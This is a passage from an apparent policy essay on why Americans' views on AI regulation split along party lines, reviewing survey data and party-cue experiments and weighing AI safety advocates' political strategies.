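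People's occupations can't have changed much in a few months, so something else must have moved these beliefs. One possible cause is speeches by Democratic politicians, who had begun to warn loudly about jobs. Another is layoffs, if they fell more heavily on the kinds of work Democrats do. The gap is small and recent, so it could shrink again.

Differences in attention to AI explain even less of any gap between the parties. When the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) asked Americans how much they had heard about recent developments in AI, 73 per cent of Republicans and 71 per cent of Democrats answered "a lot" or "some", though the two groups may have heard different things.

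### Beliefs about who is harmed

Democrats might want more regulation simply because they expect more harm from AI. Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada about how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs. They grouped respondents statistically by the pattern of their answers and found four sets of beliefs (Dolan 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

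People who expected companies to replace workers with AI favoured policies to delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans. People who expected AI to help workers preferred retraining and education. These preferences make sense given those beliefs. According to Dolan, the beliefs also line up with existing political divisions, which Borwein and her co-authors think politicians could exploit.

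Annenberg's figures make it possible to estimate how much of the gap on regulation such beliefs explain. In the spring, the share who said the government had done too little depended heavily on the effect they expected AI to have on the country:

| Expected effect of AI | Government has done too little | Democrats who expect it | Republicans who expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 43% | 4% | 10% |
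| Somewhat positive | 47% | 8% | 14% |
| Equally positive and negative | 57% | 32% | 32% |
| Somewhat negative | 79% | 21% | 19% |
| Very negative | 83% | 26% | 17% |

If people with the same expectations had answered alike regardless of party, 68 per cent of Democrats and about 63 per cent of Republicans would have said the government had done too little, excluding those who were unsure. Different expectations alone would have produced a gap of between 4 and 5 points, but the actual gap was 24 points.

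On this estimate, beliefs about AI's overall effect account for about a fifth of the gap. Beliefs about specific effects might account for more, since someone could expect AI to benefit the country overall and still want rules to protect truck drivers. In the summer survey, 66 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans expected AI to be bad for jobs, while 58 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans expected it to be bad for the environment.

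The direction of influence is also uncertain. A Democrat might favour strict rules because she expects job losses, or expect job losses because politicians she admires talk about them. Borwein and her colleagues asked people about their expectations and their policy views at only one point in time, so their survey cannot show which came first. If party cues shaped the expectations, treating them as a separate explanation would attribute some of party's influence to them.

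### Left and right in seven countries

If the American gap came from a general disagreement between left and right about regulating AI, a similar gap should appear in other countries. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They found that neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people thought AI required regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, as were people who knew more about AI.

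The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to government or to technology companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. Left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ in the designs they preferred.

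This is good evidence that people on the right do not automatically oppose AI rules. In many parliaments, by contrast, politicians divided over AI roughly along left–right lines. Voters may not have heard those politicians yet, or may not have thought the subject important enough to follow them.

The study is weaker evidence about American parties. Only 2,012 of the participants, about 14 per cent, were American, so the pooled results could obscure a sizeable division in the United States. Ideology is also different from party identification. A Republican who calls himself moderate may still follow Republican leaders, and "left" and "right" may mean something quite different to people in China. The general question was whether AI requires regulation, and someone can agree that it does while opposing every proposed bill.

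Party leaders can influence perceived risk, just as they can influence beliefs about jobs. At the time of the survey, leaders in most of these countries had said little to link the danger itself to one side. Nine months later, the Republican president of the United States called the danger a hoax, so a repeat of the study could give a different answer there.

### Experiments on opinions about AI

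A party cue experiment on an AI safety measure, such as a testing law, would test party influence directly. Several recent experiments use parts of that design.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against preemption. Each participant heard about a candidate in their own district whose party and stance on AI were randomised. The candidate was either a Democrat or a Republican and supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Participants then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

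Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties with their own voters, but preemption divided Republicans by state. In the 17 states where Trump had done best, his voters and conservatives who had not voted turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption. In the states where he had done worst, similar voters favoured such candidates.

Toscano and Stone measured how a policy changes opinions of a politician, whereas a party cue experiment measures how a politician changes opinions of a policy. Their results still bear on party loyalty, because Republicans said a candidate's position on preemption would affect their vote even though Trump had taken the same position. This suggests that they cared about more than a candidate's party. But people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and the report advises taking such answers "with a grain of salt".

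The survey also asked voters whether they agreed with statements about AI by well-known people, without telling them who had made the statements. Forty-four per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man", and 35 per cent agreed with David Sacks that the country should clear away red tape to help its companies win. If Toscano and Stone had shown the names to a random half of the sample, they could also have measured how much a Republican senator's name changed Democrats' answers.

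*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, published by IZA, a labour economics research institute) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans that varied the source of a message about AI's energy use. Some participants read that AI saves energy, and others read that it consumes a great deal. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read nothing.

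The control group's average support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies was about 42 on a scale from −100 to 100. The negative message raised support by 5.4 points and the positive message lowered it by 4.2, though the latter change could have been due to chance. All the results were almost the same whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

On this subject, content mattered more than the messenger. But the messengers were a scientist and a journalist, not party leaders, and few people build an identity around siding with either. A message from Trump or Bernie Sanders might have had a much larger effect. Environmental rules for AI companies are also not safety measures in the sense of preventing harm from what advanced AI systems do, and a 5-point effect on a 200-point scale is small.

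In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial registered in August 2026, the economist Wang (2026) planned to study identity directly by randomly assigning 600 to 800 people to think about an economic group they belong to, a cultural group they belong to, or neither. Participants would then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI, and give their views on policies about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination.

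If thinking about a group changes how people divide the money, that would show identity can influence what they care about in AI. It would not show that they follow a party, because the trial doesn't tell participants where any party stands. A factory worker who thinks about factory workers may also simply remember a good reason to fund retraining. The trial was due to run until 1 November 2026. Its registry entry, last updated on 6 September, contains no results.

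The trial could also miss effects of a realistic size. With 800 participants, it has a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is at least 0.24 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so that is a difference of

0.24 × 50 = 12 points.

A party cue that changed support for an AI audit law by 8 points could determine whether Congress passes the law, but an experiment of this size would probably not detect that change.

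## What keeps judgement on the merits, and what advocates should do

People can come to support a safety measure without judging it on the merits. If Republican voters come to favour AI audits because a Republican senator endorses them, they may turn against audits when he does. A remedy for detached stances should therefore make people's views of a policy depend less on who supports it. Most of the remedies researchers have tested concern vaccines or energy, and few tests followed people beyond a single survey.

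### Endorsements from a person's own side

Republican leaders can persuade Republicans to do something that has become associated with Democrats. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,480 Republicans. Some saw prominent Republicans endorse COVID-19 vaccines, including Donald Trump on video. Others saw endorsements from Democrats, including Joe Biden, and a control group saw none. Among those not yet vaccinated, intentions to get vaccinated were 5.7 per cent higher in the group that saw Republican endorsements than in the control group, and 7 per cent higher than in the group that saw Democratic ones. Most of the 7 per cent difference therefore came from Republicans following their own party's leaders. But the Democratic endorsements also lowered Republicans' opinion of the vaccine and made them less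 willing to encourage others to get it.

In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of Trump, a video of a public health expert, or neither. Those who saw Trump were 85 per cent more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. The expert's facts made no clear difference. But with so few people in each group, the true effect of Trump's video could be much smaller.

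People who tell a survey that they will get vaccinated don't always do it, so Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, counted actual vaccinations. In October 2021 they spent almost $100,000 showing YouTube viewers in 1,014 randomly chosen counties a 27-second video of Trump recommending the vaccines on Fox News. They estimate that the advertisement led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county, or about one for every dollar spent.

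That would be very cheap, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 50 vaccinations per county to a gain of about 260, so the advertisement may have achieved nothing. The estimated effect was also larger in counties where Trump was less popular, although all the counties leaned towards him. One would expect the opposite if loyalty to Trump had been the main cause. Perhaps the people who were still unvaccinated in his strongest counties were the hardest to persuade.

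An endorsement that wins over one party can put off the other. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, Trump's endorsement of a future vaccine made Republicans more willing to take it and Democrats less willing. In April 2021, endorsements by Biden and Barack Obama made unvaccinated people in both parties less willing, which surprised the researchers. About half of American adults had already had a dose by then, so the Democrats who remained unvaccinated were unusual and may have had weak ties to their party.

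Pink and her co-authors studied only Republicans, so their experiment could not have revealed a loss of support among Democrats. Such a loss could matter a great deal for AI measures. Voters in both parties already agree on many of them, so an endorsement from one party's leader could create a partisan division that hardly existed before.

### Joint sponsors and experts

A campaigner can reduce this risk by finding sponsors in both parties. In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022) tested whether such sponsors, or experts, would divide people less than politicians from one side. In August 2020 they asked 12,955 people in seven countries about one of two pandemic plans. One plan prioritised low case numbers and included an 18-month lockdown. The other prioritised the economy and included a six-month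 lockdown. The researchers randomly assigned people to read that the plan came from liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts such as the World Health Organization.

People supported a plan more when their own side's politicians proposed it than when the other side's politicians did. Plans proposed by experts and coalitions had broader support and divided liberals and conservatives less. These patterns held across the seven countries, and the benefit of having experts and coalitions propose plans was largest in Sweden, so the problem is not unique to American politics.

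The study had no group that saw the plan without a sponsor, so Flores and colleagues could not tell whether experts attracted support or politicians drove it away. A joint endorsement also does not necessarily make people examine a policy. Some liberals and conservatives may have accepted the coalition's plan only because their own leaders were part of the coalition. But a joint endorsement lets voters support or oppose a plan without seeming to change sides, which leaves more room for their own judgement.

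Experts persuade some groups more than others. *Partisanship, Messaging, And The COVID-19 Vaccine* compared scientific messages with partisan ones in May and October 2020. In May, the scientific messages raised the odds that people intended to get vaccinated by 32 per cent, enough to turn an even split into 57 per cent in favour. In October, they had a large effect on Democrats but no significant effect on Republicans or independents. Experts may therefore work better as neutral messengers at the start of a controversy than after several months of it.

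### Facts, warnings and corrections

In experiments by Baxter-King and colleagues, information about vaccines, unlike endorsements, changed people's intentions by similar amounts in both parties when it changed them at all. Official guidance on masks also had similar effects in both parties, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points. The effects were small, and the analyses were not preregistered. But someone who wants a vaccine because she has learned that it works has less reason to change her mind when a politician does. This fits the earlier finding that people rely less on party cues when they have clear information about a policy.

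Opponents can weaken good evidence without disputing it, by stressing that science is uncertain and influenced by politics. Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, tested ways to resist this tactic with 2,484 Americans. Half were asked about fracking, which extracts oil and gas from rock, and half about carbon nanotubes, tiny structures that can help turn sunlight into electricity.

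Some participants read a favourable scientific finding about the technology. Others read the same finding followed by a passage saying that advocates pick their evidence and that it was unclear what to believe. Some of these people had first read a warning that scientists agreed on the technology's benefits and that nobody should politicise it. Others read nearly the same words afterwards, as a correction. The table gives the share who supported each technology:

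| What participants read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 22% |
| Scientific finding | 95% | 94% |
| Finding, then doubt | 4% | 17% |
| Warning, then finding and doubt | 95% | 95% |
| Finding and doubt, then correction | 20% | 32% |
| Same, after a request to be even-handed | 85% | 76% |

The warning and the correction were so similar that most of the 75-point difference between them on fracking must come from their timing. Bolsen and Druckman think people form an opinion from what they read first and then judge later claims by it. The correction worked far better when people had been asked at the start to be even-handed and told they would have to justify their opinion. In earlier research that Bolsen and Druckman describe, a similar instruction stopped people from judging an energy law by its apparent sponsor. Encouraging people to think harder about politics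 has not had this effect, so the instruction may work because people expect to have to explain themselves to someone.

These changes are large because most participants knew almost nothing about either technology. Bolsen and Druckman say their results may be close to the largest effects one could expect. They also measured opinions in the same survey, and opinions formed from a few sentences may change again when people read more.

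A more serious weakness of the warning is that it makes people resist doubts without helping them see whether the doubts are justified. It worked in Bolsen and Druckman's study even though, as they told participants afterwards, the scientific consensus it described was debatable. An AI company could use the same method to protect a false claim that its models were safe, by announcing that experts agreed and telling the public to ignore political attacks. Asking people to be even-handed and to justify their answer is a better remedy, since it doesn't tell them which answer to reach.

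### Conversations that defy expectations

Another approach is to show people that party and opinion do not always go together. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, wrote down their position and discussed it with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as supporting the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

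They compared the other participants with those whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them, since that is the most common kind of political conversation. Before the experiment, participants rated their own party an average of 47.5 points warmer than the other. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points, mainly because they warmed to the other party. Talking to one from their own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, but mainly because they cooled towards their own party. Both conversations also made the parties seem closer together on the issue.

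Neither conversation measurably changed people's own positions. At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey, and nearly all the effects had disappeared. The exception was that people who had talked with a fellow partisan who disagreed with them still thought their party stood further from them on the issue.

These conversations warmed participants' feelings for a while but did not change their policy views, whereas endorsements, facts and warnings changed what people said they supported or intended to do. But participants in this study chose an issue that was important to them, so someone who had never thought about AI licensing might be easier to influence.

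The effect that lasted might also be more useful for AI than warmer feelings. A Republican who learns that other Republicans disagree with one another about licensing has less reason to treat a position on licensing as a sign of loyalty. In June 2026 the parties' voters gave almost the same answers on several safeguards, so a campaigner could truthfully tell people this. Nobody appears to have tested whether hearing this would make people judge the safeguards more carefully.

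### Would the remedies work for AI?

Few people hold firm views on AI safety measures, so endorsements, facts and warnings could all have large effects. Those effects could also be short-lived, because the other side's message would work just as well. The effects of early endorsements could last longer if they determined how people first understood the subject. A Republican endorsement of AI testing would probably achieve more before most Republican voters associated testing with Democrats than afterwards, as the booing of Trump's advice on vaccines suggests.

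Expert messengers are harder to find for AI than for COVID-19. Flores and colleagues tested public health bodies as messengers, and those bodies do not sell vaccines. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it, so a voter in either party could share David Sacks's suspicion that their calls for regulation are self-serving.

Experts from universities or government testing bodies have less to gain than AI companies' engineers, though some hold industry grants or hope for industry jobs. Former employees who gave up valuable shares to speak might be even more credible. An experiment could test some of this by attributing the same case for audits to an AI company's engineer, a university researcher, a government tester or no one. If Democrats and Republicans both discounted the case only when it came from the company's engineer, their distrust would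 be about the conflict of interest, not the speaker's politics.

A warning about politicised science would also need a real consensus to defend. Leading researchers publicly disagree about whether AI threatens human existence, so an advocate who said experts had settled the question would be misleading people. She could honestly defend a narrower claim, such as a test result reproduced by several independent groups. Given this evidence, the safest approach would be to publish a short, accurate description of a measure, find sponsors in both parties before announcing it, and have people without a stake in the companies explain the facts.

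### Stay out of other disputes

AI safety advocates disagree about how far to enter politics. Some want the movement to take part only in the political disputes it cannot avoid, such as those over licensing, export controls and treaties. They object to advocates giving public opinions on housing, immigration or the Middle East, because they think this makes people who disagree trust the movement less. One of them imagines an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth and spends her free time posting about zoning. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how worried she really is about the asteroid.

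These advocates treat climate change as a warning. They say industries worked hard to make it look like a left-wing cause, and activists helped by taking up every other left-wing cause as well. The advocates want safety groups to cultivate champions in both parties and give each side reasons it already accepts. Some would also hold joint briefings for politicians, give journalists of different leanings early access to reports, and set up a confidential database of AI incidents like aviation's. They hope politicians who start from the same facts will find it harder to invent their own.

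The best objection is that advocates do not control whether AI becomes a party issue. Silence about housing would not have stopped Trump from calling warnings about AI a hoax. There is better evidence that Republicans became sceptical of climate change because of politicians' messages than because of activists' opinions on unrelated subjects. Critics on the left add that the movement's wariness of their side made many safety researchers too trusting of the companies that hired them.

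A researcher could measure how much support an advocate loses by speaking on other subjects. Some participants would see only her case for audits, and others would see the same case next to her posts on immigration. If the posts reduced support for audits among people who disagreed with them by more than they raised it among people who agreed, staying silent on immigration would help her case. If support hardly changed, advocates would not need to worry about what their colleagues post on other subjects.

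### Build a popular movement

Other advocates think the movement is too small and too closed to win. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (ordinary people) describes a San Francisco protest in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. It argues that for years safety advocates relied on private meetings with executives and officials, and left the public to industry lobbyists and populist politicians. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants safety advocates to ally with people angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres. He regards all these problems as symptoms of a few unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power.

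McCoy's argument is about political power as much as persuasion. The industry has more money than the safety movement ever will, so he thinks safety advocates need allies who can bring votes and crowds. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, calls such concerns side roads to the same destination.

The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a coalition that tries to satisfy everyone could drop extinction risk, the concern that brought safety advocates into politics. Popular demands, such as a halt to data centres, can also make poor policy. Leicht thinks the movement's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could damage both. McCoy replies that Congress will act on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will decide what it does.

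Transformer reports a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. This can be used to argue both for and against broadening the movement beyond extinction risk. If hardly anyone puts extinction first, a movement devoted to it will stay small, but a larger movement would have little reason to keep working on it.

Events in 2026 slightly favour McCoy. In February, Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. He later backed the bill against releasing superintelligence, so at least one popular politician had not dropped the issue. But the bill has not passed, and Leicht worries about what survives when a coalition has to bargain. Researchers could test this worry by following bills that combine safety rules with limits on data centres and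 recording which parts the sponsors give up first. They could also survey people a year after they joined a campaign about data centres to see whether they had come to support audits.

Tone is a separate risk. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, parted with Sherman soon after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut them down. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have produced little violence against oil executives. That comparison is reassuring but weak evidence, because the two movements could differ in many ways.

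### Rely on one party

A few advocates think trying to avoid polarisation is a waste of effort. If AI safety became a Democratic cause, about half the country would support it, and the party could pass laws when it next held power. A cause that both parties like but neither cares about may never reach a vote.

Some laws that one party passes alone survive when the other party takes power, and others are cut back. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without a single Republican vote, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017. Democrats also passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 alone, and in 2025 Republicans cut back many of its tax credits for clean energy. The Affordable Care Act may have survived partly because millions of people would have noticed losing their health insurance. A law on AI testing might be easier to repeal, because nobody can point to the disaster it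 prevented.

The best objection is that support from half the country is not enough. Even if Democrats control Congress, they will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to pass a federal law before January 2029. A treaty with China would need two-thirds of the Senate, whoever was president. One party can pass state laws by itself, but Congress could preempt them, and they would not bind a developer everywhere.

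Some invented figures show what the choice depends on. Suppose a bipartisan law has a 20 per cent chance of passing in 2027 and would last eight years. A law from one party has a 60 per cent chance of passing in 2029 but would last only four, until its opponents returned to power. The expected years of protection are

0.2 × 8 = 1.6 for the bipartisan law,

0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the one-party law.

The one-party law looks better, but it would have no effect before 2029. An advocate who expects the most dangerous systems to arrive in 2028 should prefer the small chance of a bipartisan law, while one who expects them in 2030 should prefer the one-party law. Two people who agree entirely about how politics works could therefore disagree about strategy.

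Researchers could gather better evidence on how long such laws last by tracking what happens to state AI laws when control of a legislature changes, and by comparing laws that passed on party lines with laws that both parties supported. They should also count laws later weakened by the party that passed them, as in Colorado, where the state's AI law lost much of its force under a Democratic governor.

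### Calling opponents tribal

Advocates who learn about identity-driven opposition may be tempted to accuse their opponents of it, but the accusation can itself be a group signal. A Democrat who says that Republicans reject audits only out of loyalty to Trump tells her friends which side she is on, and they may admire her for it. She is also likely to apply the accusation unevenly, since the liberal students in Cohen's experiments thought that party influenced other people much more than it influenced them.

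The accusation could also make opposition firmer. If a Republican objects that audits would burden small companies and the advocate responds by talking about his loyalties, she ignores his reason, and he may conclude that she has no reply to it. If other Republicans hear the exchange, some of them will learn for the first time that Democrats regard opposition to audits as a Republican trait, so she will have given them the same cue she was complaining about.

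This is a plausible danger, but no published experiment seems to have tested it. Ferrari's warning that party cues can be unreliable reduced the influence of a Republican endorsement in one version of her experiment, so people can sometimes hear about partisan bias without hardening their views. But the warning came from a researcher and did not accuse anyone of holding a particular opinion in bad faith.

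In a test, researchers would show Republicans and Democrats an exchange about an AI audit law. In one version, the law's supporter would answer an objection about cost, and in another she would dismiss it as party loyalty. The researchers would then measure participants' support for audits and how much they admired her. They should run the same test with an opponent who dismisses the law's supporters as merely hating Trump. The accusation would help the speaker's reputation but hurt her cause if her own side admired her for it and the other side hardened its position.
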